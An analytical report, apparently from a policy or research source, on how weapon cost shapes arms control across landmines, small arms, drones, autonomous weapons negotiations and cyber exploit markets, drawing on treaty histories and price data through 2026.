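*Anti-personnel Landmines* (1996) is a study that Patrick Blagden, a brigadier who had advised the UN on mine clearance, wrote for the International Committee of the Red Cross. It reported that a mine cost about $3 to buy and between $200 and $1,000 to clear in the mid-1990s. Clearing a mine therefore cost at least 65 times as much as buying it, and whoever had laid it seldom paid for the clearance. In 1994 UN teams removed about 85,000 mines, while armies and armed groups laid an estimated 2 to 5 million.

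Military manuals required an army to map, mark, watch and maintain each minefield, which Blagden found expensive and dangerous for the army's own soldiers. Most armies avoided the expense by ignoring the manuals. In 26 conflicts since 1940, Blagden found few cases in which anyone had used mines consistently with the law or military doctrine.

A few months before governments signed the ban, Efaw, a lawyer and former US Army artillery officer, reached the conclusion the cost rule predicts. *Land Mines Have Strategic Value* argued that a worldwide ban could not succeed because mines were "simply too easy and too cheap to manufacture". Efaw predicted that poor countries and insurgents would keep using mines, and would make their own if nobody would sell them any.

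Rifles cost more, though it is hard to establish how much more because so many are traded illegally. *Weaponomics*, a World Bank working paper by Killicoat, was the first attempt to measure prices across countries, and *What Price the Kalashnikov?* (2007), from the Geneva research institute Small Arms Survey, presents the data. Killicoat tracked the Kalashnikov assault rifle because its essential features have hardly changed since 1947, so a change in price reflects the market rather than the product, and because an estimated 50 to 100 million exist. He collected prices that private buyers had paid or sellers had quoted, more than half of them from an archive of documents on the illicit arms trade. Grouping these by country and five-year period gave 326 observations from 115 countries between 1986 and 2005.

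The average price of a rifle was $471. Regional averages ranged from $156 in Africa to $927 in Western Europe, and individual prices from $12 to $6,000. A Russian contract for 1,000 or more new rifles came to about $180 each. A Chinese copy cost an estimated $40 to make, still more than ten times the price of a mine.

Killicoat's worldwide average price for a rifle was $402 in the late 1980s and $495 in the early 2000s, so prices did not collapse after the Soviet Union broke up. American consumer prices rose by more than half in that time, so if the figures are in the dollars of each year, rifles became about a fifth cheaper in real terms. The comparison is rough because the sample covers different countries in each period and includes many war zones. Small Arms Survey (2013) later cautioned that most research on illicit prices relies on second-hand figures, often from press reports.

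Price is also partly a result of control. Holding other influences constant, Killicoat found that rifles cost more in countries with effective governments and less in countries with porous borders. According to Small Arms Survey, a rifle cost about $200 less in Africa than the world average, even after adjustments for income, regulation and past wars, and it attributes the gap to porous borders. So where rifles are both cheap and unrestrained, the lack of restraint may have caused the low price, rather than the reverse, as the cost rule assumes.

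### Agreements about where guns go

The earliest broad international limit on small arms applied only to Africa. In the Brussels Act of 1890, seventeen states, most of them European, agreed to stop imports of rifles and other modern firearms into the part of the continent between 20° north and 22° south. Traders could still sell older flintlock guns there under licence. The Act's stated purpose was to suppress the slave trade, since raiders relied on guns. It also kept modern rifles from people whom the colonial powers were conquering, which is consistent with the view that strong states restrain cheap weapons that help the weak.

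The powers did not ask the consent of the people they were disarming, but each needed the others to stop selling, and they did not fully cooperate. Ethiopia went on importing rifles, many of them through French-held Djibouti, and in 1896 its army destroyed an Italian force at Adwa. Elsewhere the ban took hold largely as colonial rule did, so it is hard to separate the agreement's effect from that of conquest. In 1919 the victors of the First World War drafted a wider convention, but the United States would not ratify it, and other exporters did not want to be bound if the United States was not.

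Modern agreements also regulate the movement of guns and mostly leave ownership alone. In July 2001 governments adopted by consensus the UN Programme of Action on the illicit trade in small arms. It asks states to make unlicensed manufacture a crime, control exports, guard their stockpiles and destroy surplus weapons, but it is not legally binding. The United States announced at the start of the conference that it would reject any limit on civilian ownership and any ban on supplying groups other than governments, and the other delegations dropped both. Under the International Tracing Instrument of 2005, also non-binding, states undertake to mark every gun with its maker, country and serial number and to keep manufacturing records for at least thirty years. Police who recover a gun can then try to find out where it left legal possession.

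The Arms Trade Treaty of 2013 is binding and covers small arms along with tanks, warships and other conventional weapons. It forbids a state to transfer them if it knows that the recipient would use them for genocide, crimes against humanity or attacks on civilians. For other exports, the government must assess the risk of serious abuses and refuse if that risk is overriding. The treaty places no limit on what a state or its citizens may own. Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked consensus, so the treaty's supporters took it to the General Assembly, which adopted it by 154 votes to 3. More than 110 states have joined, including China in 2020. Russia and India never signed. The United States signed but did not ratify, and in 2019 President Trump announced that it would not become a party.

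There is little evidence that these agreements have reduced the supply of guns. They have led many states to pass laws, mark weapons and destroy surplus stocks. The estimated number of firearms in the world still rose from 875 million in 2007 to about a billion in 2017, though better counting accounts for part of the increase. The effect on trade is hard to judge because many governments do not report who ships what to whom. Reports under the Programme of Action are voluntary, and a shrinking share of the Arms Trade Treaty's parties file the annual report the treaty requires. Leung (2026), in *Small Arms and Light Weapons Flows and Transfer Controls*, a study for UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, examines these flows and assesses the UN's reporting mechanisms for gaps and effective practices. Killicoat's finding about effective governments suggests that national enforcement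 makes guns scarcer, so an international agreement might help most by improving that enforcement.

Home manufacture could weaken controls on small arms. In 2013 Cody Wilson, an American law student, published files for printing a single-shot plastic pistol, and people downloaded them about 100,000 times before the State Department ordered him to remove them. That pistol was fragile, but the FGC-9, released in 2020, is a repeating weapon designed for people who cannot buy regulated gun parts. The maker prints the frame and can make the barrel at home from steel tube. Resistance fighters in Myanmar built some after the 2021 coup, though they preferred factory-made rifles when they could get them.

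A basic printer costs a few hundred dollars, about the same as Killicoat's average price for a Kalashnikov. Printing therefore offers little to a buyer in a country full of cheap rifles and most to one in a country whose laws have made guns scarce, so it mainly threatens the controls that work. Ammunition remains a chokepoint, a step expensive, rare or visible enough to control, because a printer cannot produce the propellant or the primer that ignites it. Ammunition prices also respond quickly to war. Small Arms Survey found that prices in Lebanon closely tracked deaths during the first 19 months of the conflict in neighbouring Syria.

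Governments can hardly restrict 3D printers, which have many civilian uses. Another UNIDIR study, *Additive Manufacturing of Conventional Military Equipment* (Lopez Conte, 2026), describes how armed forces and arms makers are also adopting them. In 2024 the states in the Programme of Action agreed to set up a technical expert group on new ways of designing and making small arms.

### A ban without the largest powers

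Governments first tried to restrict mines more tightly under a 1980 convention on conventional weapons. At its review conference in 1995–96, most wanted to keep their mines, usually because their defence ministries insisted that mines were highly effective. Blagden noted that few offered evidence. The talks worked by consensus, so any state could block a stricter rule, and the conference produced only modest limits.

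Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, bypassed the consensus rule. At the end of a conference of 50 states and 24 observers in Ottawa in October 1996, he invited governments to return in December 1997 to sign a complete ban. Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026) describes the coalition behind him as small and middle powers working closely with campaign groups. When the negotiators met in Oslo in September 1997, a two-thirds majority could adopt a text. The United States asked for exceptions, including one for mines in Korea, and stayed out of the treaty when the other states refused.

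On 3 and 4 December 1997, 122 states signed the Ottawa Convention, also called the Mine Ban Treaty, and it took effect in March 1999. Members may not use, make, acquire, keep or transfer anti-personnel mines. They must destroy their stocks within four years and clear their mined land within ten. The treaty allows no reservations and has no inspectorate. Members report on their own compliance, and a network of campaigners publishes an annual survey, *Landmine Monitor*.

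China, India, Pakistan, Russia, the United States and both Koreas never joined, so the ban is only partial. But some states that did join had something to give up. Italy had been a leading exporter, and Angola, Cambodia and Mozambique had used mines in long wars. If Axworthy had waited for every major power to agree, the consensus rule would have let any one of them block the ban for everyone.

Efaw was mostly wrong about what governments would do. According to Global Rift, 94 countries have finished destroying their stockpiles, more than 55 million mines in all, and the number of states with mined land fell from 99 in 1999 to 57 in 2024. More than 50 states once made anti-personnel mines, but by 2024 only about a dozen still did or reserved the right to. Legal trade almost stopped. Even the United States, which had not joined the treaty, largely acted like a member for years. The Arms Control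 Association's *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty* reports that it used the mines in only one incident, in Afghanistan in 2002, made none, and transferred none until it sent some to Ukraine in 2024.

The treaty was only partly responsible for this, because several exporters had stopped selling mines before 1997 and some of the wars in which the most mines were laid were ending. Not every signatory complied, either. The first *Landmine Monitor*, published by Human Rights Watch in 1999, found that Angola, Guinea-Bissau and Senegal had apparently used mines after signing. In 2025 Thailand accused Cambodia, also a member, of laying new mines on their border, which Cambodia denied.

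Efaw was right about armed groups, many of which make their own mines. In Myanmar, which is outside the treaty, both the army and the militias fighting it lay mines widely. Associated Press' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026) reports 6,929 casualties worldwide in 2025, including 1,891 in Myanmar, the most of any country. The worldwide count had fallen from about 9,000 in 1999 to about 3,500 in 2013. But casualties are a poor measure of whether states are keeping the ban, because they include people hurt by old mines and other unexploded munitions. In Syria, casualties rose by more than half in 2025 as civilians returned home after the war.

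### Why the rifle survived

No army can fight without rifles, but armies could plausibly do without anti-personnel mines. The mines did not play a major part in deciding the outcome of any of the 26 conflicts Blagden studied, and he judged that they had at best a marginal tactical value under demanding conditions. Officers from eight countries unanimously endorsed these conclusions, but their endorsement is not neutral evidence, because the Red Cross convened their meeting and had been calling for a ban since 1994. Another group of military experts had unanimously told the Red Cross in January 1994 that there was no known viable alternative to the mine.

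Efaw's counterexample was the 1991 Gulf War, in which mines scattered by the US Air Force supposedly halted two Iraqi divisions. In 2002 the General Accounting Office, which audits the government for Congress, reported that the armed services had no evidence that American mines had caused enemy losses or restricted enemy movements in that war. People could at least dispute the value of mines, which nobody could do with rifles.

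Military value does not fully explain the difference, though, because governments have not agreed to limit hunting rifles or civilian handguns either, and armies have little need for those. Here the obstacle is civilian demand, since guns, unlike mines, have common lawful uses. Civilians own about 85 per cent of the world's firearms, for hunting, sport and self-defence. Police need guns too, so even Costa Rica, which abolished its army in 1948, could not give them up.

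This difference carried over into domestic politics. In 2013 the US Senate voted 53 to 46 to oppose joining the Arms Trade Treaty, even though the treaty does not regulate private gun ownership. The gun lobby had campaigned against the treaty for years. Mines had no comparable lobby, and amputees and the doctors who treated them were effective witnesses for a ban. The mine's low price also helped the campaign for a ban. Even 5 million mines a year at $3 each would have brought in only $15 million worldwide, so few manufacturers had much to lose.

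A ban on mines was also easier to define than a ban on small arms. It covers mines that the victim sets off, and permits charges that a soldier sets off by command. Rifles can't be divided this way, because the same rifle may be lawful when a soldier carries it and unlawful once a rebel captures it. Any rule has to concern who holds the rifle and what they do with it, which is why the small arms agreements deal with transfers, marking and records.

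The scope of the mine ban was not entirely clear. Negotiators exempted anti-tank mines, including those with devices that explode if someone tampers with them. The Institute for Policy Studies, a Washington think tank, records the American complaint that the treaty allowed other countries' dangerous anti-tank mines but outlawed safer American systems that combined anti-tank and anti-personnel mines. Campaigners replied that a device that explodes when touched by accident counts as an anti-personnel mine and is therefore illegal.

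A comparison of only two weapons cannot show how much each of these differences mattered. Armies' need for rifles would have been enough to rule out a ban on possessing them, while civilian demand probably explains why governments would not accept even modest limits on ownership.

### Russia's neighbours leave

Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania left the Mine Ban Treaty in December 2025, Finland in January 2026 and Poland in February 2026. They were the first members to withdraw. All five cited the change in their security since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, according to UN News (2025). The Arms Control Association reports that Finland, Lithuania and Poland plan to make mines again.

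Three states have joined the treaty since early 2025, partly offsetting the withdrawals. Landmine Monitor (2025) counted 166 parties before the withdrawals took effect, including the newcomers Tonga and the Marshall Islands. Lebanon has joined since, and *2026 Landmine Monitor out now* (2026), from the British mine-clearance charity MAG, gives the total in November 2026 as 162.

Ukraine is still a member of the Mine Ban Treaty, but in July 2025 it told the UN that it was suspending the treaty for the duration of the war. Withdrawal would not have freed it to use mines against Russia, because a member that is at war when its six months' notice expires remains bound until the war ends. *Landmine Monitor* considers the suspension unlawful. Ukraine had already failed to destroy more than three million Soviet-era mines by its deadline, and it broke the treaty's ban on acquiring mines by accepting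 American ones in 2024. UN News also reports signs that Ukraine laid new mines in 2024 and 2025.

The United States has also loosened its restrictions on anti-personnel mines. In 2022 President Biden announced limits that ruled out almost all American use of them outside Korea. The Trump administration lifted the general prohibition in December 2025, according to *Understanding Landmines*, a guide from the Quaker lobby group FCNL. This largely restored the policy of Trump's first term. Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026) links new use, production and acquisition of mines to the rise in casualties.

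A change in the threat from Russia explains the withdrawals better than a change in the price of mines. Mines were cheap long before the treaty, and every member could buy or make them at a similar cost. If a fall in price had undermined the ban, members far from Russia should have left too. Eight members shared a land border with Russia in 2025: the five that left, Ukraine, Norway, and Russia's ally Belarus. None of the other 159 or so had withdrawn by late 2026. Finland's history also supports this explanation. It stayed out until 2012 because its army wanted mines to defend its long eastern border, and it joined when an invasion seemed unlikely.

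The threat reading does not easily explain why no member left after Russia seized Crimea in 2014, or why the five governments waited three years after the 2022 invasion to give notice. During those three years, Russian minefields, which mixed anti-tank and anti-personnel mines, helped stop Ukraine's 2023 counter-offensive. The governments may therefore have changed their minds about the weapon's military value as well as about Russia. These two motives are hard to separate because mines are most useful to a country that expects a ground invasion. In early 2025 the governments also had new reasons to doubt American protection.

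Norway also complicates the idea that a threat from Russia leads states to withdraw, because it borders Russia and has kept the ban. Its border with Russia is short and lies in the Arctic, and it hosted the negotiations that produced the treaty. A threat may be necessary for withdrawal but not sufficient.

Low cost at most made it easier for governments to leave the treaty out of a fear that had other causes, because mines were just as easy to replace during the quarter of a century in which no member left. A defender of the cost rule could still point to how easily members could rearm after leaving. Finland destroyed about a million mines to comply with the treaty, and replacing them at 1990s prices would cost some $3 million, although newer types cost more. Rebuilding a fleet of battleships would have taken years and a large part of the budget. Low cost may also have helped some governments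 to join, since they knew that they could rearm quickly if they had to.

Mines may have recently become easier to lay. UN News reports that some of the new Ukrainian devices appear to have come from drones, which can scatter mines behind enemy lines without soldiers having to go there. This makes anti-personnel mines more useful than they were when Blagden assessed them. But members far from Russia can buy the same drones, and they have not left the treaty.

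## Drones, and whether controls survive a fall in price

Drones are a better test than anti-personnel mines of what a falling price does to an agreement, because mines have been cheap for as long as the treaty banning them has existed. In 1987 seven governments agreed to limit exports of large drones along with missiles. Their arrangement is still in force, and a soldier can now attack a tank with an explosive drone that costs about as much as a mobile phone.

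### What a drone costs and who has one

The word "drone" covers aircraft whose prices differ by a factor of tens of thousands. The table gives approximate figures for three kinds.

| Kind | Example | Price of one | Range | Payload |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large armed drone | American MQ-9 Reaper | $14 million in 2011; about $30 million in the early 2020s | Well over 1,000 km | About 1,700 kg |
| One-way attack drone, which explodes on its target | Iranian-designed Shahed-136 | $200,000 in 2022; $70,000 in 2025 | Over 1,000 km | About 50 kg |
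| Small first-person-view drone, which a pilot steers through its camera | Quadcopters made in Ukraine | About $500 in 2023–24 | 10–20 km | 1–3 kg |

Large armed drones did not get cheaper. The two Reaper prices are not strictly comparable, since the first is a quarter of the price of a set of four with a shared ground station, but nothing suggests a fall. The Shahed, which can do part of the work of such drones and of long-range missiles, did become cheap. A Tomahawk cruise missile costs about $2 million, nearly thirty times the 2025 price of a Shahed. The Shahed figures come from Ukrainian military intelligence. The earlier one is what Russia paid Iran, and the later one is an estimate of what Russia's own factory spends, so part of the drop may be profit that Iran no longer makes.

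Unit cost understates what an army spends on small drones. Ukraine made roughly two million drones of all kinds in 2024, and two million at $500 each would cost $1 billion. Models also go out of date quickly. *Emerging Technologies* (Peace Research Institute Frankfurt, PRIF Blog, 2026) reports that innovation cycles for drones have shrunk from years to weeks. To keep using drones well, an army needs trained pilots, workshops, and engineers who can counter the enemy's latest jamming, and the entry cost includes all of these.

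At the start of 2011 only the United States, Britain and Israel had armed drones. Michael Horowitz and two colleagues counted eighteen more states that had obtained them by 2019, most of them from China, and by the mid-2020s the total was probably around fifty. Armed groups are harder to count. Estimates from the early 2020s put the number able to fly drones at about 65, while later counts that include small local militias run into the hundreds. *The use of uncrewed aerial systems by non-State armed groups* (Estrada Bata and Morais Figueiredo, 2026) traces the technology's rapid spread in Myanmar, where groups bought commercial components, used publicly available instructions, shared what they learned and built or modified the aircraft in improvised workshops.

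### A regime written for missiles

The Missile Technology Control Regime is an informal arrangement among suppliers, with 35 members today. Its founders wanted to stop the spread of missiles that could carry a nuclear warhead. They set a payload threshold of 500 kg, their estimate of the weight of a simple nuclear warhead, and a range threshold of 300 km, what they considered the shortest range that mattered strategically in the most compact regions. A missile or drone that reaches both thresholds belongs to Category I, and members apply a strong presumption against exporting it. One that can fly 300 km with a lighter load belongs to Category II, and each government decides case by case. The regime has no inspectors, and members rely on their own intelligence to learn what the others are selling.

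A Reaper exceeds both of the regime's main thresholds, a 500 kg payload and a 300 km range. A Shahed exceeds the range threshold, but its payload is only a tenth of the threshold, so it falls into Category II. The regime does not cover a first-person-view drone that carries 2 kg for 15 km. Turkey, a member, could sell its Bayraktar TB2 to some thirty countries without breaking any commitment, because the aircraft carries only about 150 kg. China is not a member but has promised to follow the regime's main limits, and it advertises a weapons load of 480 kg for its Wing Loong II.

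Vaynman and Volpe cite a finding that the regime's controls covered only 7 per cent of drone systems in 2012. Most systems were outside the controls because armed forces had started buying small surveillance aircraft that could never have carried a nuclear weapon. The cheapest drones had not yet reached the market. The Chinese company DJI released its first Phantom, the quadcopter that made consumer drones popular, in January 2013.

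Even where the thresholds did apply, they restrained little. Until October 2023, a 2015 UN Security Council resolution barred Iran from exporting items on the missile regime's list without the council's permission. Western governments argued that Iran broke this rule by supplying the Shaheds that Russia began firing at Ukraine in autumn 2022. Iran and Russia denied it, and Russia could veto any response by the council. Russia's membership in the missile regime did not prevent the purchase, because the regime restricts only what members sell.

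The United States loosened the controls on the most expensive drones. In 2017, as Vaynman and Volpe recount, other members of the Missile Technology Control Regime rejected most American proposals to relax the rules. In 2020 Washington began on its own to treat drones that fly slower than 800 km an hour as Category II, which moved the Reaper out of the strictest category. In September 2025 the Trump administration went further and announced that it would review exports of large drones much as it reviews exports of crewed military aircraft. The United States complained that China was selling armed drones to customers Washington had refused.

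This sequence fits the trend version of the cost rule poorly, because the price of the Reaper had not fallen when the United States weakened the limit on it. It did so because a supplier outside the regime could offer an adequate alternative. American arms makers described the same problem in the 1990s, when their rivals were European. Price still played some part, because cheaper production helped China and Turkey become sellers.

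The United States also tried to win agreement on principles for armed drones. In October 2016 more than 40 governments, later more than 50, signed a short joint declaration on the export and subsequent use of these weapons. It affirmed that international law applies to armed drones and called for responsible exports and more openness about sales. The declaration was voluntary, and neither China nor Israel, both leading exporters, joined. *Why drones need to be part of the UN disarmament debate*, by the Dutch peace organisation PAX, concludes that the effort led to no concrete results. Portugal organised a joint statement on armed drones in 2024 and planned to follow it with a General Assembly resolution, which it has postponed.

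### Before and after 2006

Vaynman and Volpe divide drones into two episodes, and the change between them is among the clearest in their data. In the first, from 1982 to 2006, drones were easy to recognise as military. Civilian drones hardly existed, the main programmes served armed forces and intelligence agencies, and aircraft such as the Predator needed forward bases and special data links. Someone could have tied an explosive to a hobbyist's radio-controlled plane, but its value as a weapon would have been doubtful. The 1987 Missile Technology Control Regime and similar limits in the 1996 Wassenaar Arrangement date from this period.

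This changed in 2006, when the US Federal Aviation Administration issued its first commercial drone licence. That year federal agencies also converted Predators to civilian use, for domestic surveillance and disaster relief, by removing their weapons and most advanced sensors. Civilian and military drones then increasingly looked alike, came out of the same research and performed the same tasks, and competition in the consumer market made small ones cheap. Drones became both hard to tell apart and highly integrated, which put them in the dead zone. States considered new limits between 2006 and 2020 but agreed on none. Vaynman and Volpe count both episodes as strong support for their theory.

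Small drones became cheaper and harder to recognise over the same years and for the same reason, civilian demand, so the case cannot separate the recognisability explanation from the cost rule. Choosing 2006 also puts the break several years before the steepest fall in price. Large drones are more informative because some of them remained almost exclusively military. A Reaper still looks nothing like a drone that a farmer or a film crew would fly, yet the controls on Reapers eroded too. Competition between suppliers explains that erosion better than recognisability or price does.

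### China's export rules of October 2026

Chinese firms make the majority of the world's civilian drones and many of the motors, batteries and cameras in the attack drones that Russia and Ukraine assemble. Even cheap goods can thus have a chokepoint when one state dominates their production. On 19 October 2026 China's Ministry of Commerce announced revised export controls on drones, which took effect on 18 November. *China updates UAV export controls covering 3-hour endurance* (Chen 2026) describes the thresholds.

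China requires authorisation to export drones that can fly beyond the operator's sight for three hours or more. Those that can fly for between 30 minutes and three hours, and stay stable in gusts of 46.3 km an hour, remain controlled, but exporters can now obtain a certificate through a simpler procedure by filing information before each shipment. The ministry said it made the change because such products have become common in civilian work, and a Chinese aviation editor gave farming and power line inspection as examples. The Wassenaar Arrangement, to which China does not belong, uses the same 30-minute and gust tests but sets its upper threshold at one hour. China's limit for drones that spray liquids is also higher, at 80 litres compared with 20 on the missile regime's list.

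In the same revision, the ministry tightened controls on some higher-risk items: autopilots designed for drones, engines above 16 kilowatts, and radio equipment that lets one ground station control more than ten aircraft. A Shahed's engine has more than twice that power, so the limit would cover it. A typical first-person-view drone flies for less than 30 minutes, which is below the endurance limits, but the autopilot rule may affect the firms that build it.

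China's rules suggest that a control can survive a fall in price if the government stops trying to license what everybody already uses and concentrates on the parts and abilities that remain uncommon. This leaves the cheapest weapons uncontrolled. The rules are also one state's decision, not a restraint agreement, although Beijing notified the governments with which it holds regular talks on export controls. China can grant or refuse licences for political reasons, and other states have no say in when it changes the thresholds. According to PRIF Blog, export controls are the only part of arms control that still interests governments, because they fear what an adversary might do with the technology.

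### The autonomous weapons talks

Attempts to limit drones by function have centred on autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human decision. This category includes other weapons too, and most drones fall outside it. But jamming has given both sides in Ukraine a strong reason to add software that can steer a drone to its target after the radio link fails.

States have discussed these weapons since 2014 under the 1980 convention on conventional weapons, whose consensus rule led Canada to take the landmine ban elsewhere. In 2018, the United States and Russia were already among the few states that opposed starting treaty negotiations. An expert group held its last scheduled session in September 2026. During that session, Le Poidevin (2026) reported in *Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome* that diplomats feared it would end without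 agreement.

It did agree on a much weaker text. *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款* (Tan, 2026), an article from the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, summarises a Washington Post account of the last day. In a closed meeting, American and Russian diplomats struck out requirements that the weapons behave predictably and reliably, that states consider ethics when using them, and that a human review targets chosen by AI before a strike. The American and Russian delegations had each brought about ten lawyers, and smaller delegations could not keep up with the changes.

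In October, seven states (Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama) formally proposed negotiating a binding protocol. The plan was to negotiate for 25 days in Geneva during 2027, building on the elements agreed in September (Løvold, 2026, *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks*). The decision was up to the convention's review conference, which opened in Geneva on 16 November.

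Russia blocked the agenda on the first day. A clear majority then supported a proposal to negotiate a protocol by 2028, but every state had a veto. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the text changed through the final night. The "protocol" became "an instrument containing binding and non-binding elements". At about two in the morning the draft still contained the word "negotiate" and a reference to prohibitions and restrictions, and Russia reportedly objected to both. By half past three the delegates had replaced "negotiate" with "elaborate" and dropped the reference to prohibitions.

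The mandate the conference adopted on 21 November lets the expert group draft an instrument by consensus during 2027 and 2028, but does not settle whether it will be binding. The Swiss foreign ministry, whose ambassador chaired the meeting, called this "a significant step forward" (Ziegler 2026, *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*). The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted that there was no clear mandate to negotiate binding rules. Both descriptions are accurate, since no earlier mandate had told the group to write an instrument for adoption by a fixed date, but any member can still block it.

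According to Jurist, a legal news service, the United States argued for voluntary norms instead of treaty prohibitions. Russia raised procedural objections and argued that the existing laws of war already cover autonomous weapons. It also cited an earlier paper of its own that asked for a balance between humanitarian concerns and national defence interests. Most governments replied that those laws assume a human chooses the target.

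*US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots* (Edwards, 2026) cites the campaign group Stop Killer Robots as saying that about a dozen states, including Israel, opposed a binding instrument and 130 supported one. During the conference, the group recorded 98 states as supporting or open to negotiations.

### Why the United States and Russia refused

Military value explains this opposition better than cost. Jurist does not report either government citing price as a reason, though governments do not always state their real reasons. The proposed rules would have covered an autonomous fighter aircraft worth tens of millions of dollars as well as a $500 quadcopter. Both governments also resisted a treaty in 2018, before cheap attack drones dominated any major war.

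The identity of the opponents is also evidence against the view that low prices made agreement harder. If they had done so by increasing the number of states that have to consent, many newly capable states should have objected. Only a handful of states did, led by the richest military power. Many of the supporters would give up little, but Pakistan is an exception because it has armed drones and a hostile neighbour. It told the conference that its decision would make or break the convention's credibility.

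The United States appears to expect autonomous drones to help the strong against the weak. The aircraft may be cheap, but good autonomy also takes software, data and computing power, which favour a country with leading AI companies. Meselson's reasoning about germ weapons implies instead that Washington would favour a ban, because cheap autonomous drones help the weak against the strong. The United States also has no obvious replacement for autonomous drones, whereas it had nuclear weapons when Nixon gave up germ weapons.

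Cost still affects a drone's military value. A $500 drone that can destroy a vehicle worth millions is useful because it is cheap, and autonomy would make each drone cheaper to use, since one operator could control several. A low price may therefore give a state more reason to keep a weapon, regardless of how many other states have it. Defenders of the cost rule usually leave this effect out of their argument.

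The military explanation does not fit some of the deletions. Several of the deleted provisions resembled the Pentagon's own 2023 directive on autonomous weapons, which requires human judgement in checking such systems. American forces were already operating under similar rules, so accepting the provisions would have required little immediate change, but a shared text would have restricted Washington's freedom to change its policy later. In June 2026 President Trump ordered an update of the directive within 90 days, and by late September the government had not published one.

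### Drones in ceasefires

States that will not accept a general limit on drones may still accept one with a particular enemy for a limited period. *Integrating Uncrewed Aerial Systems into Ceasefire Agreements* (Khotcholava, 2026), a UNIDIR study published two days after the Geneva conference ended, describes the problems drones create for ceasefires and offers practical options to mediators, negotiators and monitors. Ceasefire terms on drones are use norms, and only the parties to the war have to agree to them, however many other states own the same aircraft.

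Ceasefire terms need more care than they did when a ceasefire mainly meant stopping gunfire. The parties have to decide whether a surveillance flight is a violation, since the same small drone can find a target or drop a grenade on it. If both armies fly the same commercial model, monitors may be unable to tell whose drone they saw. Monitors also need drones of their own, and a blanket ban on flights could ground them.

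Ukraine and Russian-backed forces tried a ban on flying any kind of aircraft in the Donbas region, starting in July 2020. International observers could keep using their own drones. Recorded ceasefire violations fell steeply for some months and then climbed again. In October 2021, Ukraine used a Bayraktar drone to destroy a howitzer that it said had been shelling its troops.

The truce in Yemen held better. In April 2022 the Houthi movement and the government, which a Saudi-led coalition supported, agreed to stop offensive operations by land, air and sea, including across Yemen's borders. Houthi missile and drone attacks on Saudi Arabia almost ceased, as did Saudi air strikes. Neither resumed on the old scale when the truce formally lapsed that October, although a drone killed Bahraini soldiers near the border in September 2023. Throughout this period the Houthis, an armed group that has signed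 none of the agreements on missiles or drones, could still build long-range drones cheaply. They held back while each side had something to lose from the other's attacks.

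## Cyber tools, and whether states can limit what they cannot count

Monitors cannot count the cyber tools a government holds the way they can count drones crossing a ceasefire line. Vaynman and Volpe define cyber weapons as applications of information technology meant to gain unauthorised access to computer systems, or to deny, degrade or disrupt them. Many depend on a flaw in someone else's software. Code that uses such a flaw is called an exploit, and a flaw still unknown to the software's maker is called a zero-day.

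### Why a cyber tool is unlike a weapon in a depot

The US National Security Agency (NSA) kept an exploit for Microsoft Windows for more than five years, according to former officials. Other governments could not see that it had one. The NSA reportedly told Microsoft about the flaw only after learning that somebody might have stolen the tool. Microsoft issued a patch in March 2017, and a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers put the exploit online in April. In May, North Korean hackers used it to spread WannaCry, which locked computers in about 150 countries and forced British hospitals to cancel appointments. In June, Russian military intelligence used it in the NotPetya attack, which did an estimated $10 billion of damage worldwide.

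Stealing an artillery shell from a depot leaves one fewer shell there, but when the Shadow Brokers obtained NSA exploits, the agency still had its own copies. Once the exploits were public, anyone could copy them for free. A limit on the number of copies would achieve nothing, because a state with one copy of an exploit can attack as many computers as a state with a thousand.

A patch can quickly make an exploit useless, but only on computers whose owners install it. WannaCry spread two months after Microsoft released a patch for the flaw it used. TrendAI, a security company, studied criminal markets from January 2023 to January 2026 and found sustained demand for exploits of flaws that were already public.

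Inspection would endanger the inspected state even more than in the cases Coe and Vaynman studied. An inspector who examined an exploit would learn the flaw behind it, and the inspector's government could then protect its own systems or use the flaw itself. A state would therefore lose much of its arsenal by declaring it. The inspector could never confirm that the declaration was complete, since the missing items might fit on a memory stick.

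### Finding a flaw, buying an exploit, running a campaign

The "cost of a cyber weapon" may mean the cost of finding a flaw, of buying a working exploit, or of running a campaign against a chosen target. Ellis (2026), in *What Is a Bug Worth?*, attributes much of the confusion about this market to people treating different goods as one. A bare flaw, a complete chain of exploits that takes over a device, and access to a particular victim's data have different buyers and prices.

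Most exploit prices that newspapers quote are offers. *Confirmed Historical Prices of Offensive Vulnerabilities and Exploits* (2026) classifies two famous figures as offers: $2.5 million from the broker Zerodium for an Android exploit, and $20 million from Operation Zero, a Russian broker. One of the better-documented sales is the $900,000 that the FBI paid the firm Azimuth to open the iPhone of a gunman who had attacked an office party in San Bernardino, California.

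The prices offered for phone exploits have risen steeply. In 2012 a chart in Forbes put an iPhone exploit at $100,000 to $250,000. In 2019 the highest offer from the broker Crowdfense was $3 million. By 2024 it was offering up to $7 million for an iPhone chain, and $9 million for one that took over a phone by text message without its owner touching anything. Apple and Google had hardened their phones in the meantime, so an attacker needed several flaws that worked together, and governments were bidding for the few chains that existed.

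Finding a flaw got cheaper over the same period. Vlcek, in *The Economics of Security Vulnerabilities*, notes that asking a leading AI model to find one costs pennies while brokers pay millions for a working exploit chain, and concludes that discovery is not really becoming a commodity. Vlcek's company sells AI tools for finding flaws, so it has an interest in that conclusion. Ellis's distinction could also explain the price gap, because brokers pay for secret, reliable chains and a cheap search usually finds something less.

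The cost of a campaign varies most. According to an American indictment of March 2025, the Chinese contractor i-Soon charged Chinese agencies $10,000 to $75,000 for each email account it broke into. Most experts attribute Stuxnet, the code that wrecked Iranian uranium centrifuges around 2010, to the United States and Israel. It was far more demanding to build. It used four zero-days and required detailed knowledge of the machinery in one plant. Anyone could copy the finished code for free, but it was of little use against other targets.

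### What AI changed in 2026

In July 2026 Anthropic reported that its Claude Mythos Preview model, working with one researcher, had found an attack on HAWK in about 60 hours. HAWK was a candidate for a US standard for digital signatures that quantum computers could not forge, and it had withstood two years of expert review. The attack halved the scheme's effective key strength. For the smallest version of HAWK, it cut the expected work of recovering a key from about 2⁶⁴ operations to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million. The computing cost about $100,000 at the rates Anthropic charges customers.

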